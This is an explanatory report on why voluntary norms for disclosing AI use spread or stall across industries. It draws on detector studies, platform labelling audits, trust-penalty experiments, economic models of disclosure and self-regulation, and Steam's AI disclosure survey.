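# Why voluntary AI disclosure norms spread or stall across industries

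## What counts as disclosing AI use, and how its spread is measured

AI disclosure means telling other people that artificial intelligence (AI) helped make a piece of work, such as an advertisement, a news story, a research paper or a video. It became a practical question after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and fluent text, and soon realistic images, became easy to produce. International bodies of journal editors issued guidance in 2023. Meta, LinkedIn and Google promised in 2024 to help users recognise AI-made images, and the European Union's AI Act has legally required some disclosures since August 2026. Advertisers, newsrooms and stock image libraries wrote their own rules over the same period. The rules spread fast, but disclosures often did not follow, and explanations for this differ.

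A disclosure norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, that people will say so when they use AI to make something. Saying that such a norm has spread may mean that organisations have a rule, that people follow it, or that the audience sees the disclosure. One can easily happen without the others. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a formal rule but its everyday practice stays the same.

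Policy adoption, the share of organisations with a written disclosure rule, is the easiest of these to measure because researchers can count the rules. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined 65 computer science conferences and found rules at 35. But 29 of those rules borrowed closely from the policies of a few large professional societies, so the count reflects far fewer than 35 separate decisions. None of the societies' policies specified what details a disclosure should contain.

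The disclosure rate is the share of works that carry a disclosure, and it depends heavily on whether the denominator is all works or only those made with AI. If two articles in a hundred disclose AI use, the rate is 2% of all articles. Among articles made with AI, the rate is 50% if four of the hundred were made with AI and 4% if fifty were. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) report that about 70% of journals had AI policies, while about 0.1% of all papers disclosed AI use. Researchers usually count disclosures by searching for words such as "ChatGPT" or "language model" and reading the matches. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) applied this method to parliamentary documents in two languages and found no disclosures, although a detector showed a steady rise in AI-written text.

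Compliance doesn't guarantee that the audience sees a disclosure, since an author can comply in full by telling only an editor. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Use of AI by Authors* asks for a description of AI use in both the paper and the cover letter, which readers never see. Labels on social media can also be hidden from immediate view. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four platforms, found that 60% of the AI labels on Instagram were directly visible, while the rest appeared only in the post's description, a click or two away.

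### Declarations, labels and what stands behind them

Most of the rules rely on self-declaration, in which the maker discloses AI use through a statement, a tick-box or a label. A platform can also label a post itself when its software finds signs of AI in the file, regardless of what the uploader disclosed. Rijsbosch and colleagues could distinguish creators' labels from platforms' labels only on Instagram and TikTok, where they found that creators had applied roughly 40% of the labels.

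An AI label is a notice, visible to the audience, that AI made or altered the content. Provenance metadata is machine-readable data that is attached to a file and records its origin. The main standard is C2PA, which users see under the name Content Credentials. According to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, C2PA metadata can include the camera model, the editing software or the AI system that generated the file. A watermark is a signal built into the content itself that software can detect. Ordinary viewers learn nothing from metadata or a watermark until somebody turns it into a label.

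Many rules do not require disclosure of every AI use. Those with a materiality threshold require it only when the use could mislead the audience about something that matters. Under the disclosure framework of the American advertising trade body IAB (2026), a retailer that generates pictures of its furniture in various rooms from written prompts should disclose this. A supplement company that puts AI-generated kitchens and gyms behind real photographs of its bottles does not need to, and neither does a hotel that uses AI to remove tourists from footage of its property. An unlabelled advertisement can therefore use a good deal of AI and still comply, so an outsider who counts every missing label as a breach will overcount breaches.

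Rules also differ in whether and how they are enforced. The IAB framework is voluntary, and its second version, published on 18 August 2026, still carries no enforcement authority, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Other rules are set by gatekeepers, organisations that control access to an audience or a market, as a condition of that access. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) required authors in its position paper track to state how they had used AI, and allowed them to use it only for copy-editing and similar changes to the text. It then ran a detector on the submissions and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Other rules are law. The AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form, and those who use it to disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. It exempts people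 who use AI in a purely personal capacity, which may cover a large share of social media users.

### Estimating use that nobody declared

To calculate what share of AI-made work is disclosed, researchers need to know how much exists in total, including undisclosed work. For text, they usually use a detector, a program that gives a single document a verdict or a score. Developers train some detectors on large collections of human and AI writing. Others use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, because AI text tends to contain more predictable words than human text. A detector can wrongly flag human text (a false positive) or miss AI text (a false negative).

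The best detectors are now very accurate on clear cases. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial detector Pangram 4.1, whose maker employs one of the paper's authors. The detector flagged none of 9,687 human texts and caught about 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Quality varies a lot by product, though. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found open-source tools that misclassified up to 78% of human text. Evasion also sometimes works. The research group Epoch AI had three language models imitate particular authors' styles. The three commercial detectors it tested missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, and about a quarter or more of those in scientific prose.

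Small false positive rates distort estimates most when AI use is rare. Suppose AI wrote 100 of the 10,000 articles in an archive, and a detector catches 90% of AI articles but wrongly flags 2% of human ones. It flags 90 AI articles and 198 human ones, so the archive appears to be 2.9% AI-written instead of 1%, and humans wrote more than two-thirds of the flagged articles. The disclosure rate is also underestimated. If 50 of the 100 AI articles carried a disclosure, the true rate is 50%, but dividing those 50 by the 288 flagged articles gives 17%. If AI had written half the archive, the same detector would have estimated its share at 46%, which is close enough for most purposes.

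A researcher who knows both error rates can undo the distortion:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the example this gives (2.88 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 1%. But the error rates come from test collections, which may not resemble the material under study. A researcher who assumed a false positive rate of 1% instead of the actual 2% would get 2.1%, about twice the true figure.

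Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set an open detector to a threshold that gave 1% false positives on benchmark text. When they ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost no page contained text from a language model, it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, apparently because site templates set it off. They used those old pages to measure the false positive rate for each type of page, subtracted it, and estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Checking a detector against text older than ChatGPT is probably the best single safeguard available, and a survey that lacks it deserves less trust. The check matters most when AI use is low. For example, Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of American newspapers that put AI use at roughly 9% of articles. If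 a detector wrongly flagged 2% of human articles, those errors would make up about a fifth of such a total.

"AI use" is harder to define when a person writes a text and a model tidies it. Some of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even if the model changed only about 2% of the words, while Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Tests of how detectors treat light editing have produced conflicting results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of abstracts after a model had lightly edited them within journal guidelines. The NeurIPS organisers tried permitted edits on ten passages, and Pangram flagged none. The question seems unresolved, because the two tests used different instructions and cut-off scores, and ten passages is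 a very small sample.

Detector settings matter about as much. When the NeurIPS organisers had Pangram judge papers in stretches of about 100 words, instead of the default 250 to 350, the share of papers with at least 90% of their text flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The detector also missed more AI text at this setting. Of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, only seven still reached the 90% mark. Some detectors also return a "mixed" verdict, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found, using essays from before ChatGPT, that counting those verdicts as AI use raised false positives sharply. Where a rule exempts language polishing but the detector counts it, part of the measured gap between use and disclosure comes from people who were not required to disclose anything.

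Some studies estimate how much of a large body of text is AI-generated without classifying individual texts. They measure how often particular words occur in known human text and known model text, then calculate which mix of the two would make the word counts in the new text most likely. According to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), the work that introduced this maximum-likelihood method estimated that language models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text of peer reviews at AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. The method suits questions about whole fields and years, but it cannot identify an individual who failed to disclose. He and Bu, who used it on journal abstracts, acknowledge that it also cannot distinguish polishing from wholesale generation.

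That limit matters because undisclosed AI use often comes to light through a judgment about a single text. Such exposure, meaning discovery by someone other than the user, can rest on very little evidence. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

### Test posts

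Auditors can avoid having to detect AI images and video on social platforms by generating files with known AI tools, posting them without declaring AI use, and recording which ones the platform labels. In 2025, the online publication Indicator did this with 516 posts on five platforms, and 169 were labeled correctly. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 59 uploads of 17 files from ten AI tools across four platforms. A day later, 36 of the uploads had labels.

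An auditor knows whether each file is AI-made, which no detector study can match, but the audits are not representative. Rijsbosch and colleagues used one prompt, for a person walking down the street, and one new account on each platform, and most of their files still carried the metadata that the AI tools had attached. People who want to deceive can remove that metadata before posting, so the 61% may well make the platforms look better than they are. Comparing audits is also risky. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images in Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, and 14 of 17 files six months later, but the mix of tools had changed too, so the difference may not be due only to changes Instagram made. Audits that use only AI-made files also cannot measure how often a platform mislabels real photographs.

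The alternative, which Rijsbosch and colleagues also used, is to sample users' posts and judge them by eye. Among 400 posts found through keywords such as "war" and "flood", they identified 43 deepfakes, 14 of which carried a platform label. This method is closer to what users encounter, but it depends on the judges spotting the fakes. Five posts in the wider sample carried AI labels even though the judges had marked them as unclear or as showing no sign of manipulation, so the most convincing fakes are probably missing from the count.

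### Who can check

The five industries differ in who can verify a declaration. Journal editors handle a manuscript before anyone else reads it but do not see how the author wrote it, and ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns them that authors may not disclose AI use even when asked. Social platforms are technically best placed to check, because they receive the file itself with any metadata still attached. Someone looking at a finished advertisement or news story has little evidence of whether AI was used.

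| Industry | Who must disclose | To whom | Who can check | What happens to those who do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | The brand or its agency, if AI use could mislead a reasonable consumer | Consumers, by label; platforms, by metadata | Platforms that read the metadata; regulators who investigate | Nothing under the IAB framework itself; laws against deceptive advertising still apply |
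| Journalism | Reporters and outlets, under each newsroom's own code | Editors first, then readers | Editors; outsiders only through detectors or visible errors | Usually an internal matter: a correction, a withdrawn story or discipline |
| Academic publishing | Authors | Editors at submission; readers in the paper | Editors and reviewers, mostly by asking; a few venues with detectors | Correction or a misconduct finding under ICMJE guidance; rejection at NeurIPS |
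| Stock imagery | Contributors, where the library accepts AI images | The library at upload; buyers through the catalogue | The library's own reviewers | Usually refusal or removal of the image, or loss of the account |
| Social platforms | Creators of realistic AI content on TikTok and YouTube, and on Instagram for video and audio; X has no such rule | The platform and viewers | The platform, through metadata and its own detection | The platform may add a label itself, or restrict or remove the post |

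## Do audiences reward disclosure or punish it? Two opposed explanations

Outsiders can seldom check whether someone used AI in a piece of work, so most disclosure depends on whether the maker wants to disclose. There are two opposed explanations of what makers want. According to the reward view, audiences value openness, so makers who disclose gain trust or customers and other makers have to follow. According to the penalty view, audiences think less of people who use AI, so anyone who can keep quiet does. The penalty view fits He and Bu's finding that almost no academic papers disclose AI use. But a well-known economic argument supports the reward view and implies that makers cannot stay silent for long.

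### Why silence might become suspect

Audiences want to know when AI has been used. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, summarise recent surveys in *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an article for the Mexican business school EGADE. The surveys found that most people think AI users should disclose their use, although many hesitate to do so themselves. About two-thirds of the news readers in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) preferred detailed disclosures, even though those were the ones that lowered their trust.

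A maker with unwelcome news can ignore demand for disclosure. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument, known as unraveling, for why such makers would disclose anyway.

Suppose five freelance writers each sell one article. Clients will pay $100 for an article with no AI text, and a dollar less for each percent that AI wrote. AI wrote 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the five articles, so they are worth $100, $75, $50, $25 and nothing. Each writer knows her own percentage and can prove it at no cost. Clients know the five percentages but not which article each belongs to.

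1. If all five stay silent, clients pay the average, $50. The writers with the $100 and $75 articles can get more by proving their figures, so they do.
2. Clients now know that a silent writer is one of the other three, whose articles are worth $25 on average. The writer with the $50 article therefore gains by disclosing.
3. Two silent writers remain, and clients will pay them $12.50. The writer with the $25 article discloses.
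4. Only the writer whose article is entirely AI-written is still silent, and clients now pay nothing for silence.

Even a writer who used AI for three-quarters of her article ends up disclosing it, because clients correctly infer that writers who say nothing used more. Nobody forces her to disclose, and clients don't reward honesty for its own sake.

### Where the argument breaks down

Unraveling requires makers to know what went into their work. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it can stop partway if some of them don't. Suppose five more writers join the market who cannot tell how much AI their articles contain, perhaps because subcontractors wrote them, and these articles are worth $50 on average. Clients cannot distinguish these writers from the ones who know and won't say. The writers with the $100, $75 and $50 articles still disclose. The silent writers' articles are then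 worth about $39 on average, so the writers with the $25 article and the worthless one do better by keeping quiet.

Something similar probably happens with AI. Editing software often has AI features built in, agencies buy work from freelancers, and researchers in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) were unsure which uses they should disclose. Rules that ask for disclosure only of material uses give more people an innocent reason to stay silent.

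Audiences must also treat silence as bad news, but people in laboratory games often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave one player private information and let that player decide whether to reveal it to another. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Senders seemed to understand this, since how much they withheld closely followed their beliefs about how receivers would act, and those beliefs were accurate on average. Such feedback is scarce outside the laboratory, where a reader who mistakes an AI article for a human one usually never finds out.

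The experiments on AI content mostly show the same leniency. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 Americans a very short story written by an AI model. Each person saw it with a human author's name, the AI model's name or no author line. Their typical estimate of how long it took to write was 148 minutes with the human name, 6 minutes with the AI name and 75 minutes with no name. So readers did not treat the missing name as a sign of AI.

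Labelling some items can make unlabelled ones more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which unlabelled items gained credibility when others carried warnings, even after participants were told about the labelling policy. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which labels on AI images made people more receptive to false claims that came with human-made images. But Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, cite work by Sietsema and colleagues on news labels, in which unlabelled misinformation did not gain credibility.

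People do become suspicious when they know AI work is circulating. Jakesch and colleagues showed participants human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon as such a mixed market, where readers come to suspect even books without an AI label. The view that audiences reward disclosure may therefore become more accurate as AI content spreads and audiences learn to expect it.

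Verification seems to be the biggest problem for the reward view. The chain in the example starts with a writer who proves that she used no AI. An admission of AI use needs little proof, because few people would make it falsely. A denial is worth money and anyone can make one, but a writer usually cannot prove it once the text is finished. If the writer who used no AI has no proof, all five writers can claim to have used none, clients go on paying $50, and the unraveling never starts. Participants in the *AI Disclosure with DAISY* research often described disclosure as an "honour" system for this reason.

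Denials of AI use are easier to verify than they were. Provenance metadata can support a photographer's denial, and a negative result from one of the best detectors is decent evidence that a text was not generated wholesale by AI. It is much weaker evidence that the writer did not use AI for ideas, research or light editing.

### The evidence that disclosure lowers trust

The best-known case for the penalty view is *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Those disclosing AI use included professors, supervisors, job applicants, analysts, designers and investment funds. The tasks ranged from routine emails and application letters to estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements. Students, legal analysts and hiring managers were among those judging the disclosers.

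Trust fell in every experiment, and Ober (2025) reports three of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These are changes in questionnaire ratings, so a firm whose rating drops 18% will not necessarily lose 18% of its investors.

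Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to a loss of legitimacy, meaning the sense that someone is acting properly for the setting. People still expect human effort in writing and judgment, and a disclosure draws attention to its absence. Trust still declined when the person said that AI had only done the proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. It also declined whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. This counts against the reward view, which implies that audiences should reward voluntary disclosure more because it is better evidence of honesty.

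Being exposed by somebody else damaged trust more than disclosing AI use did. Schilke told Ober that exposure was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) suggests that being upfront may still be the better policy.

In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann looked more closely at the mechanism. They first asked 130 people about an acquaintance in human resources who says she uses ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Of these, 76 had concerns about whether this was appropriate, describing it as unusual, lazy or insincere. In an experiment, 94 participants then imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half of them learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their average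 trust in him was 2.38, 15% lower than the 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI. The standardised difference was 0.46, which researchers usually call medium-sized. A replication confirmed the pattern. AI help may cause particular offence in a dismissal letter, so the figure may not apply to a sales report.

All of these experiments measure how audiences react. There is less evidence that makers stay silent because they expect this reaction. Some participants in the DAISY research said they would describe their AI use only in general terms, or only if it was substantial, because they worried about what readers would think. In Jin and colleagues' game, which did not involve AI, senders also withheld information according to how they expected receivers to respond.

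### When disclosing pays

Disclosure costs trust and exposure costs more, so the better choice depends on the chance of exposure. Let D be the trust that someone loses by disclosing AI use, compared with staying silent and escaping notice. Let E be the loss if somebody else exposes it, and p the probability of that. Disclosing costs D for certain. Silence costs E with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its expected cost is p × E. A person who wants to lose as little as possible should disclose when

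p × E > D, or equivalently p > D ÷ E.

The warehouse experiment gives D = 2.81 − 2.38 = 0.43. It did not test exposure, so any value of E is an assumption. If exposure lowers trust twice as much as disclosure does, the director should disclose only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. If it lowers trust three times as much, the threshold is 33%. If the trust scale starts at 1, as such scales usually do, average trust cannot drop by more than 1.81, so the threshold cannot be lower than about 24%. On trust alone, the director was therefore better off staying silent if his chance of exposure was below that. Most people who polish an email or a report with AI probably face a much smaller chance.

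Exposed authors can also lose a job, a prize or a conference place, which raises E. If E is twenty times D, disclosure is the better choice at any chance of exposure above 5%. The risk also accumulates, so someone who publishes 50 pieces, each with an independent 2% chance of exposure, has a 64% chance of being exposed at least once. If an audience marks an author down only once for being an AI user, a regular author has much more reason to disclose than someone who publishes a single piece.

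Wu and colleagues built a formal model of an online platform that requires creators to label AI content, and its condition for disclosing turns out to be the same rule. In the model, viewers value labelled AI content at a fraction f of its quality v. If the platform catches a creator who concealed AI use, viewers multiply that value by a further factor k, and the platform imposes a penalty, written here as F. The platform detects AI with probability β. Comparing the creator's payoffs from disclosing and concealing, and rearranging, gives

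β × [v(1 − fk) + F] > v(1 − f).

The right-hand side is D, the value lost to the label. The term in square brackets is E, and β replaces p. Wu and colleagues illustrate their results with β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. At those values and with no penalty, creators disclose only if their viewers discount AI content by less than about 23%. If a creator's viewers discount it by half and v is 1, then D is 0.5, E is 0.6 and the expected loss from concealment is 0.36, so she conceals. A penalty of just under a quarter of the content's value would make her disclose.

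Platforms may not want to impose penalties. In the model, the platform's most profitable penalty falls as AI content improves and eventually reaches zero, because penalties and labels reduce the engagement that earns the platform money. Schilke and Reimann argue that mandatory disclosure needs robust enforcement, since otherwise people who comply end up worse off than those who conceal their AI use.

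In terms of the rule, the two views differ on the size of D, which is therefore the main empirical question. On the reward view D is zero or negative, so makers should disclose even if nobody could catch them, whereas on the penalty view D is positive and disclosure depends on enforcement.

### How general the penalty is, and whether it is fading

The largest set of experiments is on creative writing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments in which 27,491 participants rated AI-written samples. Participants who believed an AI model had written or helped write the text gave lower ratings than those who believed a human had written it alone. The average penalty was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. The researchers varied the form, the characters and what participants had read about AI's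 abilities, but found no dependable way to remove the penalty. They attribute it to the texts seeming less authentic. One experiment asked participants whether they would give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample. The AI label made no detectable difference to that choice, so the lower ratings may overstate the effect on behaviour.

Other experiments suggest that disclosure harms audiences' opinion of the author more than their opinion of the work. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally with or without an AI label, but considered the labelled author less qualified. In a probability sample of British adults, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited* (2025) found that a label made an article seem less accurate and had few wider effects. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and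 Romania* (2026) reports that studies of advertising have found both positive and negative effects.

It is less clear how much the extent of AI use matters. In a preregistered experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a penalty for both AI-written and AI-assisted messages. AI systems that review research papers seem to distinguish more sharply between the two kinds of use. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that these systems did not mark papers down for disclosed AI assistance, but all of them did when the disclosure said that AI had done all the work.

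Todasco and Cesare's fiction experiment found no significant penalty. Readers rated the story 4.72 out of 7 with a human name and 4.52 with the AI name. That difference is about 4%, close to what Raj and colleagues found, but the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size, so I would not count it as evidence against the penalty. The average also combines different reactions, since readers with negative attitudes to AI preferred the story under a human name and those with positive attitudes did not.

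A study of programmers gives better evidence that the penalty can disappear. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers assess the same four pieces of code. A note with the code stated whether the author had used AI, and a label gave the author's rank. The AI note had no detectable effect on ratings of the author's competence (a standardised difference of −0.07), while a senior title raised them. Nearly 98% of the engineers used AI to write code themselves, and on average they rated their comfort with disclosing it at 6.17 out of 7.

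Butler and colleagues compare this result with an earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company where 41% of engineers had adopted AI. Reviewers there rated authors who used AI as 9% less competent, but the whole penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. The Microsoft experiment was large enough to rule out a penalty of that size. Its main weakness is that nobody checked whether each engineer noticed the AI note. Engineers mentioned AI in their written feedback in 28 of 238 reviews with the note and 7 of 236 without it, so some clearly noticed it, but inattention could explain part of the result.

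These findings conflict with *The transparency dilemma*, where a favourable attitude to technology shrank the penalty but frequent AI use did not. One possible reason is that code reviewers can inspect the work itself, whereas a student cannot easily tell whether a professor graded well. Another is that the penalty depends on whether AI is normal for the particular task, so someone who uses it daily for email may still object to it in a dismissal letter. Schilke and Reimann's follow-up partly supports the second reason. They propose that disclosure first makes the behaviour seem untypical, which then leads people to question the discloser's commitment and sincerity. If AI use becomes routine, it may no longer seem untypical, and the penalty should shrink. They caution that their data do not establish this order.

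So the penalty is probably real for most audiences and small or absent among people who use AI for the same work. None of these experiments shows whether it is fading, because they compare different people at one moment. A lower penalty among engineers who have adopted AI could mean that using it reduces people's objections, or that people who never objected adopted it first.

### What would settle the question

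The most useful experiment would sell the same work in a real market in three versions, one with an AI disclosure, one with no statement and one with proof that a human made it. Buyers would need to know that much of the work on sale was made with AI. If the version with no statement sold no better than the disclosed one, buyers would have become suspicious of silence, and the reward view would be right. If it sold better, the penalty view would be right. Todasco and Cesare used three similar versions, and readers rated the story with no author line lowest, at 4.37. The differences were well within chance and the readers were not spending money, but a larger version would be cheap to run. Repeating it every year would also show whether the penalty is fading.

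A second test is how makers respond when a journal or platform announces that it will start checking submissions for AI, which raises the chance of exposure while the audience stays the same. If the disclosure rate among works made with AI then jumped, that would suggest makers had kept quiet because they expected a penalty and didn't expect to be caught. The reward view predicts that disclosure would rise without checks wherever audiences had come to expect AI use and ask about it.

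## The case for outside pressure: liability, gatekeepers and professional codes

If disclosing AI use reduces trust, people have little reason to do it unless somebody is likely to expose them. But others besides the audience can also penalize concealment. Courts can award damages, online shops can refuse to sell a product, and professional bodies can discipline their members. Three further explanations attribute the spread of disclosure norms to these outside pressures, and they could hold whether audiences reward or punish openness.

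### Lawsuits and the threat of legislation

The simplest legal explanation is that companies are most careful about AI where they could be sued. A stock image library that promises to cover its customers' legal costs takes a risk with every picture whose origin it doesn't know, and Getty Images cited legal concerns when it banned AI-generated images in 2022. If liability is the main pressure, the companies with the most legal risk should have the strictest rules, even if their audiences don't care about AI.

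Liability gives a company a reason to find out about AI use but not necessarily to tell the public, and it can even discourage disclosure. Images generated entirely by AI have no copyright in the United States, so a studio that labels its artwork as AI-generated may also be telling competitors that they can copy it.

Companies may also regulate themselves because they expect a law. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, the economist Thomas Lyon called American companies' sudden shift to volunteering environmental improvements "strange, if not downright suspicious". One explanation he considered was that cutting pollution also cuts costs. Another is that companies volunteer modest improvements to prevent stricter regulation, which *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) turned into a formal model.

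The model depends on the fact that campaigning for a law is expensive. Suppose a readers' group values a law requiring labels on AI-written news at $10 million, and a campaign that is certain to succeed would cost it $4 million. If publishers do nothing, the group gains $6 million by campaigning, so it campaigns. Now suppose publishers adopt a voluntary labelling rule that the group values at v million dollars. The law would add only 10 − v to that, so the group campaigns only if

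10 − v > 4.

Publishers can therefore prevent the law with a rule worth $6 million to readers. If that rule costs them $3 million and the law would cost them $8 million, they save $5 million. Readers are $6 million better off either way. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, counting the costs of political campaigning.

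More generally, let B be the value of the law to the group, K the cost of the campaign and q its chance of success. The weakest voluntary rule that prevents a campaign is worth

v = B − K ÷ q.

Voluntary rules should therefore be stronger when a law is likely and campaigning is cheap. If the campaign in the example had only an even chance of success, a rule worth $2 million would be enough. At a 40% chance or lower, publishers wouldn't need to do anything. This example is simplified; in the full model, the strictness of the law also depends on how hard each side lobbies.

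Maxwell and colleagues tested their argument on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies reduced their releases when membership grew. The measure is imperfect because a rise in membership may also mean that more customers object to pollution, in which case some of the pressure came from them.

The experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* presented voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials to test whether voluntary action weakens demand for a law. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation, most strongly when every company in the industry took part. This creates a free-rider problem, because a company that stays out still benefits if the others prevent the law. A trade body such as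 the IAB can help by writing a single rule for everyone.

The arithmetic above assumes that readers know how well the voluntary rule works. They can read a published policy but usually can't observe the disclosure rate, so publishers might avoid a law by adopting a rule that hardly anyone follows. Critics have made the same charge against Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme. The threat of legislation may therefore explain policy adoption better than it explains disclosure.

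Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep promises of this kind. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Some had committed to police themselves and had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency, which offers lower penalties in return. Short and Toffel examined whether compliance then improved. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

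The finding about threats fits poorly with the pre-emption model, because it suggests that companies are least likely to keep the promises they make under pressure. But the two studies measured different things. Maxwell and colleagues studied how the general prospect of new regulation affected pollution itself, which companies had to report publicly. Short and Toffel studied commitments that individual facilities made to a regulator that already had power over them. Together, the studies plausibly suggest that the threat of a law changes conduct when outsiders can measure it, but may otherwise produce mostly promises. That would be a problem for AI disclosure, because an inspector can measure a factory's emissions far more easily than the amount of AI in a finished advertisement.

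If the threat of legislation drives disclosure norms, companies should adopt rules while legislators are considering a law, as the European Union was in 2023, and their efforts should weaken when the threat recedes. A company that fears lawsuits under existing law has no reason to time its efforts this way.

### Gatekeepers and the example of Steam

A gatekeeper can ask every maker directly about AI use before granting access, so a maker who wants to hide it has to lie instead of staying silent. The gatekeeper can also refuse access, which may hurt the maker much more than an audience's disapproval would. On this explanation, disclosure spreads where a gatekeeper asks for it, can check the answers and gains from checking. If any of these conditions is missing, disclosure should stall.

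Valve, which runs Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, was wary of games with AI content in 2023 because of legal concerns. In January 2024 it began to accept most of them, provided developers promised that their games contained nothing illegal or infringing (Kerr, 2024, *Valve welcomes AI games onto Steam*).

Developers must also complete Valve's *Content Survey* before they can submit a game for review. They describe any content they made with AI during development and any that AI generates during play. For the second kind, they must explain how they prevent the AI from producing illegal material. Valve's staff then compare the answers with the game and its store page. Valve shows customers most of the disclosure on that page, according to The Decoder's *Valve tightens review process for games with generative AI content on Steam*.

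In January 2026 Valve clarified that Steam's AI disclosure question covers content that players consume, not tools that only make developers more efficient, as PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reported. Developers must still give a clear yes or no, according to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*.

Disclosures have risen quickly. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* gave these figures on 1 December 2026, taken from the tracking site SteamDB:

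| Year | Games released | Games with an AI disclosure | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12.0% |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22.1% |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 41.7% |

For October 2026 alone the share was 49.9%, according to CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026).

The best evidence that Valve's rule caused some of this comes from its first weeks. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, fragwyz found that the share of games with AI disclosures jumped from about 1% to about 7% in February 2024, when the first games submitted under the rule appeared. Developers' use of AI is very unlikely to have grown sevenfold in a month. But Valve had also just started accepting most games with AI content, so part of the jump probably came from games it would previously have rejected.

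The later growth in disclosures is weaker evidence. By fragwyz's estimate, monthly releases with an AI disclosure rose from about 13 before the rule to about 530, while releases without one rose from about 1,030 to 1,320. If developers who already used AI had become more open, releases without a disclosure should have fallen. They rose, so most of the growth in disclosures probably came from a large increase in games made with AI.

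Nobody knows what share of the games made with AI carry a disclosure. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, an independent count that also puts the share of 2026 games with a disclosure at about 41%, cautions that a game without one may still have been made with AI. Even so, that share is far higher than the roughly 0.1% of academic papers that disclosed AI use in He and Bu's study. The direct question probably explains some of the difference.

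Many game developers may also disclose AI use because they have so few players that they risk little by doing so. GamesRadar+ cites a count by Alinea Analytics in which 83% of the games, demos and add-ons released on Steam in one month never had more than ten players at once. But big releases such as Arc Raiders and NBA 2K27 also carry disclosures, and their publishers have plenty to lose.

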